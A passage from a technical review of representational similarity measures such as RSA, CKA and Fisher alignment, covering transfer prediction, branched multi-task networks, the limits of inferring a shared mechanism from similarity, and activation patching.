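| Random weights, same encoder | 0.608 |

RSA separated the good starting points from the bad ones, and the bad ones were worse than random weights. Within the good group, the differences are too small to test RSA's ranking. Dwivedi and Roig emphasise that the encoder already trained on semantic segmentation was not the best start for this segmentation task, and suggest that this was because the two image collections differ. However, that encoder scored only 0.004 below the best, a gap that could easily be variation between training runs.

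### Duality diagram similarity

In *Duality Diagram Similarity* (2020), Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts transfer better than RSA. Their framework rescales each network's activations, computes a table of similarities or distances between the images, and then compares the two networks' tables. RSA and CKA are special cases. They tried 36 combinations of rescaling and similarity function on the 17 Taskonomy tasks, using 200 images. To compare the tables, they correlated them after the same kind of centring that debiased CKA uses.

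The table gives the average rank correlation with Taskonomy's winrates for four of the six functions, before and after standardising each neuron over the images.

| How the images are compared | Original activations | Standardised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.632 | 0.842 |
| Pearson distance | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| Cosine distance | 0.742 | 0.864 |
| Laplacian kernel | 0.815 | 0.860 |

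RSA, as Dwivedi and Roig had used it, scored 0.767. The inner product without standardising, which is essentially debiased linear CKA, did worst. Standardising made it better than RSA. Standardising the neurons of the earlier network [3X, Y] raises its CKA with Y from 0.11 to 0.71, which suggests why. Counting a small feature as present seems to predict transfer better, probably because the layers trained on the new task can amplify it.

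Dwivedi and colleagues estimate that Taskonomy's 3,000 transfers took 47,886 hours of computing, so the 17 × 17 transfers in this comparison would take about 4,600 hours. Computing the similarity scores instead took less than two minutes. Neither figure includes training the 17 original networks, which both approaches require.

The score of 0.86 may be too high, because the researchers chose the best combination on the same 17 tasks they used to evaluate it. The inflation is probably small, since all six functions scored between 0.84 and 0.87 with standardised neurons. The choice of probe images matters more. For semantic segmentation on Pascal VOC, the version with the Laplacian kernel had a correlation of 0.77 with transfer when the probe images came from Pascal VOC, but only 0.58 with Taskonomy images and 0.52 with NYUv2 images, both indoor collections. The probe images should therefore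 come from the new task's data.

### Choosing the layer to transfer from

Engineers who reuse a network usually attach the new decoder to the last layer of its encoder. Dwivedi and colleagues tested whether they could use similarity to choose a better layer. They compared each of the four blocks of a ResNet-50, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with the Taskonomy encoders. Block 1 was most similar to the encoders for 2D tasks, block 3 to those for 3D tasks and block 4 to those for semantic tasks. They then trained decoders attached to every block.

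| Task and data | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, Pascal VOC (error) | **0.658** | 0.686 | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| Surface normals, Pascal VOC (error) | 18.09 | 15.59 | **14.39** | 15.11 |
| Depth, NYUv2 (error) | 0.322 | 0.290 | **0.207** | 0.208 |
| Semantic segmentation, Pascal VOC (overlap) | 0.257 | 0.392 | 0.627 | **0.670** |

In every row, similarity suggested the block that turned out to be best (in bold), although blocks 3 and 4 were practically tied for depth. Edge detection and segmentation gave the same result on NYUv2 as on Pascal VOC. For edges, attaching the decoder to the last block, as is usual, would have raised the error by 37%. This is good evidence for keeping similarity scores separate by layer, because a single average for each pair of networks could not have shown where to attach the decoder.

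### Branched networks

In a network that performs several tasks at once, sharing layers saves memory and computation but risks negative transfer. Vandenhende and colleagues use RSA to decide where the tasks should separate:

1. Train one network per task, all with the same encoder and under the same conditions.
2. Choose D locations in the encoder where the tasks could branch apart.
3. Pass the same images through every network (500 in their experiments) and compute the RSA score A(l, i, j) of every two tasks i and j at every location l.
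4. List all the trees that fit a given budget of parameters or computation. In such a tree, tasks that have separated do not share a layer again.
5. Choose the tree with the lowest total dissimilarity.

The dissimilarity of two tasks at a location is 1 − A(l, i, j). At each location, the tree divides the tasks into groups that share the layers there. The cost of a group is the dissimilarity of its two least similar tasks, and a group with only one task costs nothing. One averages the costs of the groups at each location and adds up the averages:

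$$\text{cost}=\sum_{l=1}^{D}\frac{1}{b_l}\sum_{\text{groups }G}\;\max_{i,j\in G}\big(1-A(l,i,j)\big)$$

where b_l is the number of groups at location l.

Suppose there are three tasks and two locations, with these invented dissimilarities:

| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Location 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If all three tasks share both locations, the cost is 0.2 + 0.8, or 1.0. If they share the first location and C splits off at the second, the two groups at the second location have costs of 0.2 and 0. These average 0.1, so the total is 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. The next table compares these two trees with some of the ten others, assuming that every copy of a block has the same number of parameters.

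| Tree | Location 1 | Location 2 | Total cost | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Split off C at location 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Split off B at location 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 3 |
| Split off A at location 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Separate all three at location 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Split off C at location 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Separate networks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

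With a budget of three blocks, the method splits off C at the second location. With four, it gives C its own encoder from the start. With six, it uses separate networks, as it will for any set of tasks if the budget allows. The method measures only the possible harm from sharing and ignores any benefit one task gives another, so it can show which tasks to group under a given budget but not whether sharing is worthwhile.

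The method also works best when similarity falls with depth. Swapping the two rows of dissimilarities makes the tasks start far apart and converge, but leaves each pair's average unchanged. The best tree with three blocks then has a dissimilarity score of 0.85 instead of 0.3, because tasks that share anything must share the first location. The method would have the same problem with language models whose representations of two tasks are most alike in the middle layers.

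### How well the branched networks performed

Vandenhende and colleagues first tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, with three tasks: labelling the type of object at each pixel, separating individual objects, and estimating depth. The RSA scores fell over the four blocks of the ResNet-50. To check the method's choices, the researchers then trained every grouping that branches in the last three blocks. For most budgets, the method had chosen the grouping that performed best.

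Sharing the whole encoder lowered performance by an average of 3.33% relative to three single-task networks, while the best branched network lowered it by 0.96%. The branched network had 116 million parameters, compared with 138 million in total for the single-task networks. Some methods that keep an encoder for each task and exchange features between the encoders slightly outperformed the single-task networks, but they require more computing resources.

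The second test used five varied Taskonomy tasks: scene classification, semantic segmentation, edges, depth and keypoints. The competing method in the table is the earlier one by Lu and colleagues, which groups tasks by difficulty. The percentages are average changes relative to single-task networks, which together have 224 million parameters.

| Parameters | Groups chosen with RSA | Groups chosen by difficulty |
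|---|---|---|
| 174 million | −11.88% | −24.5% |
| 188 million | −12.66% | −48.32% |
| 196 million | −4.93% | −8.48% |

RSA produced better groups at all three sizes. Sharing the whole encoder, with 130 million parameters, lowered performance by 22.5%. But a lower cost did not always give a better network. The network with 188 million parameters did slightly worse than the one with 174 million, even though a larger budget cannot raise the minimum cost.

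The averages also combine very different results for individual tasks. In the network with 196 million parameters, segmentation improved by about 10% and edge detection by 5%, while depth error grew by 23%. Edge detection accounted for more than half of the lead over the rival method at that size. The rival method also chooses its groups one layer at a time, whereas Vandenhende and colleagues compare whole trees, so some of the advantage may come from the search rather than RSA.

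Another uncertainty is that the scores come from networks trained on one task each, but the tasks in a branched network are trained together. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that joint training can make representations much more alike, with CKA scores as low as 0.48 between networks trained on single tasks but above 0.84 between networks trained on two tasks each. Tasks that look too different to share a layer when trained separately may therefore be able to share it when trained together.

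### Identical representations, different updates

All these predictions rely on activations. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that activations cannot always determine how training will change a network's output layer. This layer multiplies the final activation vector a by a matrix of weights W, which gives a score for each possible label. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is

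$$\nabla_W L=e\,a'$$

where the prime again marks a transpose. The error vector e contains the predicted probability of each label, minus 1 for the correct label. For two examples with activations a₁ and a₂ and errors e₁ and e₂, the inner product of the gradients is

$$(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(e_1\cdot e_2)$$

If the errors are orthogonal, the updates are orthogonal too, however similar the activations are.

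For example, suppose a network classifies film reviews using four output labels: favourable, unfavourable, spoiler and no spoiler. One task uses the first two labels, and the other uses the last two. Suppose also that a favourable review gives away the ending. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to "favourable" and 0.4 to "spoiler", the errors are (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) for the first task and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.6) for the second. Their inner product is 0, as it would be for any other pair of reviews, because the tasks have no labels in common. But both tasks use the same reviews, so the network's activations are the same for both. Any measure computed only from the activations must therefore give the two tasks the same score as a task compared with itself.

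Sweeney compares updates across whole tasks with a quantity called Fisher alignment. For examples drawn independently from tasks i and j, its numerator is the average of

$$(a_i\cdot a_j)^2\,(e_i\cdot e_j)^2$$

and dividing by the corresponding lengths for each task gives a score from 0 to 1. In a language model, e has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so storing the full table of error products would take about 61 gigabytes per task for Llama-3.1-8B. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, uses random projections of a and e to compress each task into 4,096 numbers, and then takes the cosine between them.

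One weakness is that squaring removes the sign. Two tasks with exactly opposite updates, where training on one would harm the other, have the same alignment as two tasks with identical updates. A high alignment therefore means that two tasks change the output layer along the same directions, but possibly with opposite signs.

### Testing the update-based method

To test the prediction in a language model, Sweeney changed only the words the model had to use as labels. The prompts came from three sets of questions and always ended in "The answer is". The correct label was Yes or No in one version, True or False in another, and Correct or Wrong in a third. The model computes its activations at the end of the prompt before it receives the label, so they were identical in every version.

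Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and measured how much training on one version helped with the others. Each run had six versions, so there were five possible sources for each target. The second experiment used 100 domains of ordinary text, with 24 candidate sources for each target. The table shows how often each method picked the best source.

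| What the method compares | Changed label words | 100 text domains |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and errors (FisherSketch) | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Errors only | 72.2% | 41.3% |
| Activations only | 20% | 46.3% |
| Random choice | 20% | 4.2% |

When the label words were changed, activations necessarily gave no information. Comparing errors alone did slightly better than FisherSketch, but the difference was only three choices out of 54 (nine runs with six targets each). On ordinary text, activations did as well as FisherSketch, and both picked sources that gave about 98% of the best available transfer. The domains in that test differed in their text, which activations reflect.

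The result matters most for comparisons within one unchanged network, where activations depend on the prompt but not on what counts as a correct answer. It matters less for Dwivedi and Roig, because training each of their networks on its own task's labels affected its representations. Anyone comparing mean task activations in a language model should check whether the tasks differ in their inputs or mainly in their labels.

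Sweeney notes that the theorem concerns only the output layer and requires both tasks to use the same set of possible outputs. Even when updates to that layer are orthogonal, one task can still help another through earlier layers, or after the output layer is replaced. The theorem also does not imply that CKA is uninformative in general. In a vision transformer, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the exact Fisher alignment of the output layer. The results may also change with the stage of training or the fine-tuning method.

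LEEP and LogME, two earlier methods that also use labels, estimate how well a source network's outputs or features fit the target's labels. *Less is More* (2024) describes them as among the best ways to select sources, but notes that the target's data must pass through every source network. In a small experiment where Sweeney varied how many labels two tasks shared, LogME predicted transfer as well as the alignment of errors did, with correlations of about 0.98 for both. The simpler LogME may be enough when there are few labels. FisherSketch is mainly useful for vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more.

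### Transfer between language tasks

Other experiments confirm that transfer between language tasks can depend on details that have little to do with their subject. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on each of several datasets and tested each version on the other datasets. Training on code raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, more than training on arithmetic did. Training on word problems did not improve accuracy on code, which fell by about one point, possibly because of noise.

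Training on product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 31.8% to 38.7%, but training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart reviews from 63.6% to 40.0%. A symmetric score cannot predict both results because it is the same in both directions. Training on film reviews or on toxic comments raised accuracy on Flipkart reviews to about 85%.

Label proportions explain part of this. About 20% of the Flipkart reviews were negative. When Krishna and colleagues raised this to 50%, the trained model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77% to 58%. The task and the kind of text were the same, so a comparison of mean activations might barely have distinguished the two versions. The study shows how hard it would be to predict transfer from activation similarity, but it did not test how well any such measure would do.

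In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested how well gradients predict transfer between 67 grammatical tasks. Each task required a model to prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on each task separately and measured the effect on the other tasks. The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients correlated with transfer at about 0.7 in all three models. In the largest model, with 203 million parameters, the correlation with transfer was only 0.39 for overlap in the weights the tasks changed and 0.16 for overlap in vocabulary.

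A link between gradients and transfer is to be expected. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for two tasks, a small training step of size η on task A changes the loss on task B by approximately

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$$

so the loss falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 20 steps. Their results show that the relationship survives a short run of training, but the gradients could change considerably over thousands of steps.

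Unlike Fisher alignment, this cosine can be negative, which matters for tasks that resemble each other but conflict. One group of tasks in the study involved irregular verbs such as "broke" and "broken", used either as verbs or as adjectives. In the largest model, training on one use lowered accuracy on the other by 97% of the maximum possible drop. The two tasks concern the same small set of words, so a measure based on their inputs could easily have predicted that training on one would help the other.

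When tasks share parts of a network, it can be better to freeze those parts than to train them. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified components that mattered for two language tasks and froze them while fine-tuning on one. In every configuration, performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing components generally limits forgetting, so attributing the benefit to the overlap requires a comparison with freezing the same number of components that the tasks don't share. The same study found that CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell most in the last tenth of the layers, but a large change there doesn't by itself identify which components to freeze.

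## Why similar representations do not establish a shared mechanism

An engineer choosing a source network needs only a similarity score that predicts transfer. Interpretability researchers often want to conclude from a high score that a network performs both tasks by the same mechanism. Experiments have shown that scores can be high for networks that compute different things, and low even when the computation is the same.

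### What "the same mechanism" could mean

In the weakest sense, two tasks share a mechanism if they use the same features. For example, depth estimation and edge detection might both rely on the outlines of objects. A stronger claim is that the same components, such as particular neurons or attention heads, perform both tasks. Sharing a mechanism can also mean sharing an algorithm, a sequence of intermediate steps that different components could carry out in different networks.

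*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives an example of how different algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One network might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "A without B" and "B without A", then add them.

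| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.20, so in this case a low score does reflect a difference in algorithm. Reordering the neurons in one network would change what the neuron at each position computes, but not the algorithm or the score. CKA therefore cannot show whether neurons at the same position in the two networks compute the same thing.

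The choice of measure also affects which mechanisms seem to match. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures within RSA pick out different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that RSA gives no way to tell which of these mechanisms matter for recognising objects.

### The chain of inferences

To get from a high average to a shared mechanism, a researcher has to establish each of these statements in turn:

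1. The average similarity across layers is high.
2. Similarity is high at the layers that matter for both tasks.
3. At those layers, the two representations have the same geometry, meaning that they arrange the inputs in the same way.
4. Both tasks use the same information from those representations.
5. The network turns that information into outputs by the same causal steps.

Each statement can be true while the next is false. Inspecting similarity at every layer addresses the gap between the first two, since a mean can hide low similarity at an important layer. The other gaps remain even if the researcher has found the right layer.

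### High scores without the same geometry

A high overall score may reflect only the coarsest differences between inputs. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the second-to-last layers of 16 language models on sentences from the web. The average RSA score between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% of sentences to the other in at least one model, and to about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5%.

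Part of this drop could be noise, because small errors easily reorder nearly equal distances. Still, the models' representations match much better on which sentences are far apart than on how nearby sentences are arranged. If a task depends on a fine distinction, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, the overall similarity score may mostly reflect other differences between sentences.

Lampinen and colleagues studied why some distinctions dominate a network's representations. They trained small four-layer networks to output two features at once from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two largest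 principal components of one network's activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks learned all of them perfectly. The bias was common but not universal. With moderate dropout and the Adam training algorithm, the small networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In one set of image experiments, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets favoured shape, although both learned colour more easily.

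Two networks can therefore look alike because they share an easy feature, as the earlier networks [3D, X] and [3D, Y] do. Lampinen and colleagues checked for such effects by training networks on different pairs of features, with five random seeds per pair, and comparing them with RSA. Some networks scored as more similar to networks trained on entirely different features than to networks trained on the same ones. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances.

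### The same geometry without the same information

Suppose two networks both represent the four earlier photographs as [X, Y], where neuron X encodes indoor or outdoor and neuron Y encodes day or night. The CKA between their representations is 1. But if one network's output depends only on X and the other's only on Y, the networks use none of the same information for their tasks. The same can happen when one unchanged network performs two tasks, as in the earlier example of film reviews.

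The geometries can also match when the networks represent different features, if those features vary together across the inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues link inferring a shared mechanism from similar geometries to contradictory findings about networks and primate vision in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Klabunde and colleagues summarise an experiment by the same group in which certain pixels leaked information about an image's class, and the locations of these pixels affected the RSA scores between models.

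An invented example with three classes shows how this can happen. Network A recognises objects by shape, and network B uses only a bright pixel whose column indicates the class. The table gives the distances between classes in each network for two ways of placing the pixel.

| Pair of classes | Network A, shape | Network B, dog in column 1, cat in 2, truck in 6 | Network B, dog in column 1, truck in 2, cat in 6 |
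|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat and truck | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and truck | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| RSA with network A | | 1 | −1 |

Network B ignores shape in both cases, but its RSA score with network A goes from perfect agreement to perfect disagreement when the pixel moves. With hundreds of natural images, unrelated features are unlikely to produce a perfect match, but they can produce partial matches much more easily because many features of natural images occur together. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of biological vision, although these networks fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

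Klabunde and colleagues also describe a test for such co-occurring features. Researchers generated new images that produced the same representations in one network as the original images did, but lacked many of the usual co-occurrences. On the new images, the CKA between that network and another fell sharply. The original score had depended on features that occur together in natural images, even though the two networks did not use them in the same way.

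Cui and colleagues found that networks with random weights can also score highly on shared inputs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores, although the filters in the first two layers looked very different and were not equally useful for classifying images.

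### What the scores show about linear readouts

Similarity scores do measure something about the information in a network. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives several common measures from what a linear readout could extract.

A readout tries to predict a target z, which assigns a number to each of n inputs, such as 1 for indoor photographs and −1 for outdoor ones. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the neurons, Xw, where X is the centred activation matrix and w is the list of weights. Suppose we choose the weights to maximise

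$$\frac{1}{n}z'Xw-\frac{b}{2}w'w$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the size of the penalty. The best weights are X′z/(nb), so the readout's predictions are XX′z/(nb). A second network with activations Y gives the predictions YY′z/(nb) for the same target. The inner product of the two sets of predictions is

$$\frac{z'XX'YY'z}{(nb)^2}$$

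CKA is the normalised average agreement between linear readouts from the two networks. Averaging this agreement over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between inputs gives a result proportional to tr(XX′YY′), the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives exactly the CKA score.

Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives the average squared correlation from CCA. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends on whether amplifying a weak signal should be penalised. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but readouts can be close on average even when the Procrustes distance is large.

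CKA averages the agreement between two networks' readouts over random targets, with no special weight for the labels of the actual tasks. The networks [3X, Y] and X have a CKA of 0.99. Their readouts agree perfectly, up to scale, when the target is whether a scene is indoors. But when the target is whether it is day, the second network's readout gives zero for every photograph. This failure hardly lowers the score, because most random targets produce much larger predictions along X than along Y.

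Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixed targets may suit comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. To compare two tasks, one could train a readout for each task's labels on both networks and compare the predictions. This would show whether both networks contain the relevant information in an accessible form, but not whether either network uses it, because the researcher chose the readout's weights and the network's next layer may have quite different ones.

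### The same readouts from differently organised units

Two networks can support the same readouts even when their individual neurons respond to different combinations of features. If one network has neurons X and Y that each respond to only one of two features, a rotation gives another network with neurons (X + Y)/√2 and (X − Y)/√2 that each respond to both. The CKA between the two networks is 1 because rotations don't change CKA.

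Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether differences in organisation can go undetected in trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an added objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

Bertram and colleagues compared how the networks organised their neurons by treating each neuron as a point determined by its responses to the inputs. Specialised neurons form separate clusters of points, and neurons with graded responses form a continuous cloud. Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures the difference between two such arrangements by how well the distances within one set of points can be matched to those within the other. The table gives averages over 20 seeds, and its first three rows show similarity to ordinary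 networks.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the neurons that matter for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |

The RSA and CKA scores did not respond to a change that almost halved the similarity in organisation. This is more surprising than the size of the drop, since the added objective directly changed that organisation. The differences in blurred accuracy and in overlap were statistically significant but modest. They support the claim that the networks used their components differently, but are weaker evidence that the networks followed different algorithms. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their method identifies causal circuits.

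They also found that a small subset of neurons can reproduce most of a population's scores. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, all their measures were near their maximum with 5% of the neurons if they chose informative ones. For RSA and CKA, even randomly chosen neurons were enough. A high score for a whole layer therefore doesn't show that most of its neurons play similar roles.

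### Shared mechanisms with low similarity

A low score also does not show that two tasks have different mechanisms. Suppose both tasks depend on the same feature H, but one network also represents a feature A, and the other a feature B, three times as strongly as H. The representations are then [3A, H] and [3B, H]. If A, B and H are uncorrelated, the CKA is only 1/82, or about 0.01, even though both networks use H to produce their outputs.

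The cosine between two tasks' mean activations can also be low even when the tasks share a mechanism. Suppose each mean activation is the sum of a shared component of length 1 and its own component of length 3, and all three components are orthogonal. The cosine is then 0.1, but later layers could still use only the shared component.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that a low-variance feature can matter to the output. By changing one network's activations along the direction for its hard feature, they could reverse its answer on that feature for every input without affecting its answer on the easy feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variance. In their RSA comparison, two networks that each computed whether sums were odd looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. This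 may be partly because hard features, such as XOR, can be built from intermediate steps in more ways. Some of these pairs may therefore have computed the same feature with different algorithms.

Davari and colleagues showed how to lower CKA without losing the information that a classifier needs. They took one layer's representations and moved some of the activation vectors a distance c in a fixed direction. As c grows, the difference between the moved and unmoved inputs dominates the variance, and the CKA between the original and altered versions approaches

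$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved vectors}\|^2}{\text{average squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, γ is the participation ratio of the original representation, and both lengths come from the centred original activations. Shifting the whole representation does not change CKA, so moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving all the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 20 and one outlier whose original length was typical, the limit is about 0.0004. The change has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement.

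They tested this on the representations of 10,000 images in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved one class without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell towards 0, yet the same linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both the original and the moved representations. Moving a single image's representation could also lower CKA drastically, but they had to move it much further.

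Davari and colleagues then retrained a whole network to keep its original outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The original accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.4% after they raised the similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it between all layers. They also made the table of scores look like a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Raising the similarity between all layers moved the representations of some images of one class far from the rest, much as in the mathematical result.

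These experiments show that similarity can change substantially while behaviour hardly changes. They don't show that the mechanism stayed the same, because retraining could also have changed the network's internal steps. The changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations may not occur in many applications. They consider the risk greatest when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

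Similarity can also vary without any difference in how a code works. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider four neurons that represent an angle. The neurons' preferred angles are 90° apart, and each neuron's response falls to zero as the stimulus moves 90° from its preferred angle. Rotating all four preferred angles by the same amount does not change what the population can represent, and a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers the stimulus angle perfectly.

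If the neurons' preferences are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a stimulus at any of these angles activates one neuron, and the responses to any two of these stimuli have an inner product of 0. After a 45° rotation of the preferences, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and the responses to neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of 0.5. On these four stimuli, the CKA between the original and rotated codes is 0.82. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, so the rotation can matter if a task gives vertical and horizontal a special role.

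Harvey and colleagues cite a larger example, an experiment in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but had different representational geometries.

### When hard tasks leave few solutions

Similarity is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when networks with different mechanisms rarely score just as high. If a task is hard enough, there may be few efficient ways to solve it, so networks with different mechanisms would be rare. *Contravariance Theory* proves versions of this idea for networks built from alternating linear and nonlinear steps.

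In the theory, two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one's representation into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match one to one, apart from scale. Weak alignment at one layer doesn't imply strong alignment, since the networks might mix the same features differently. Weak alignment both before and after a nonlinear step is more restrictive. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its response bends at zero. No linear map can remove this bend, so if the next layer uses it, the other network must have a neuron that bends at the same place.

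For two networks that solve the same task, the theory derives

$$\text{share of neurons that match}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}$$

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of the same design must use there to reach the same performance. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 800, at least 80% must match. An easy task with m = 50 guarantees only 5%. A further theorem starts from weak alignment at the final compared layer and shows that, under stronger conditions, the neurons in earlier layers must match too.

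This is a serious reply to the experiments above. Handwritten digits are easy to recognise, so a network can organise its neurons in many ways. Lampinen and colleagues used small networks with artificial features, and Davari and colleagues added an objective that ordinary training lacks. None of these results shows that two efficient solutions to a hard task would differ as much. *Contravariance Theory* also cites evidence that harder tasks make the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike across random seeds, even as their weights become more different.

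However, earlier layers match only under demanding assumptions. Each network must be minimal, with no redundant neurons, and its weights must not fall into a set of exceptional cases. Random weights would almost never fall into this set, but training doesn't choose weights at random, and the paper leaves open whether it favours these cases. Nobody has measured m for large networks, though the paper argues that m/d may often be moderate or high and suggests estimating it by pruning neurons or narrowing layers.

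The main results also concern two networks that perform the same task. The argument about bends may extend to different tasks if their networks are weakly aligned on the same inputs at two successive layers. Similarity across a nonlinear step would then be better evidence of a shared mechanism than similarity at one layer. But the final outputs of different tasks generally aren't linear functions of each other, so the theorem that works backwards from the end of the network doesn't apply.

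Even when all the assumptions hold, raw RSA and CKA may not detect the agreement. *Contravariance Theory* finds that both are affected by structure that is irrelevant to the task, such as duplicate neurons. Suppose two networks both represent features X and Y, but one has nine copies of the neuron for X and the other has nine copies of the neuron for Y. Their tables of inner products are 9XX′ + YY′ and XX′ + 9YY′, so their CKA is 18/82, or 0.22. A linear map can account for the copies. The paper proposes removing such redundancy before using RSA or CKA, which leaves a core geometry that its theorems cover.

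A nearly perfect CKA is more useful because it guarantees a good fit under rotation and scaling, and therefore weak alignment. But the score must be very close to 1, since it can be 0.99 even when a feature is missing.

According to *Contravariance Theory*, the argument for matching individual components in transformers works for the neurons inside feed-forward blocks and, in a modified form, for attention heads. It doesn't work for the residual stream, where only weak alignment carries over from layer to layer. Most depth profiles for language models come from the residual stream, so these profiles cannot show that two tasks use the same components, even under the theory's assumptions.

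## Testing for a shared mechanism by intervention

A depth profile shows which activations resemble each other, but not which ones the network uses to produce its answers. Researchers test this by changing activations while the network runs and measuring how its outputs change. If the same change affects two tasks in the same way but does not affect unrelated tasks, this is evidence that the two tasks share at least one step of their mechanisms.

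### Activation patching

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give an example with opposites. The clean prompt pairs "Hot" with "Cold" and "Big" with "Small", then asks for the partner of "Clean". The corrupted prompt pairs "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small", so the model can no longer infer that it should give an opposite. The test has four steps:

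1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of the correct answer, "Dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replace that component's activation with the stored one, and let the model compute everything that follows.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

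Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.85 on the clean prompt, 0.05 on the corrupted prompt and 0.35 after the patch. The patch has restored 0.30 of the 0.80 lost to the corruption, or about 38%. Researchers often patch in the component's average activation over many clean prompts, so that the patch carries information about the task and not one particular answer.

### Patching between two tasks

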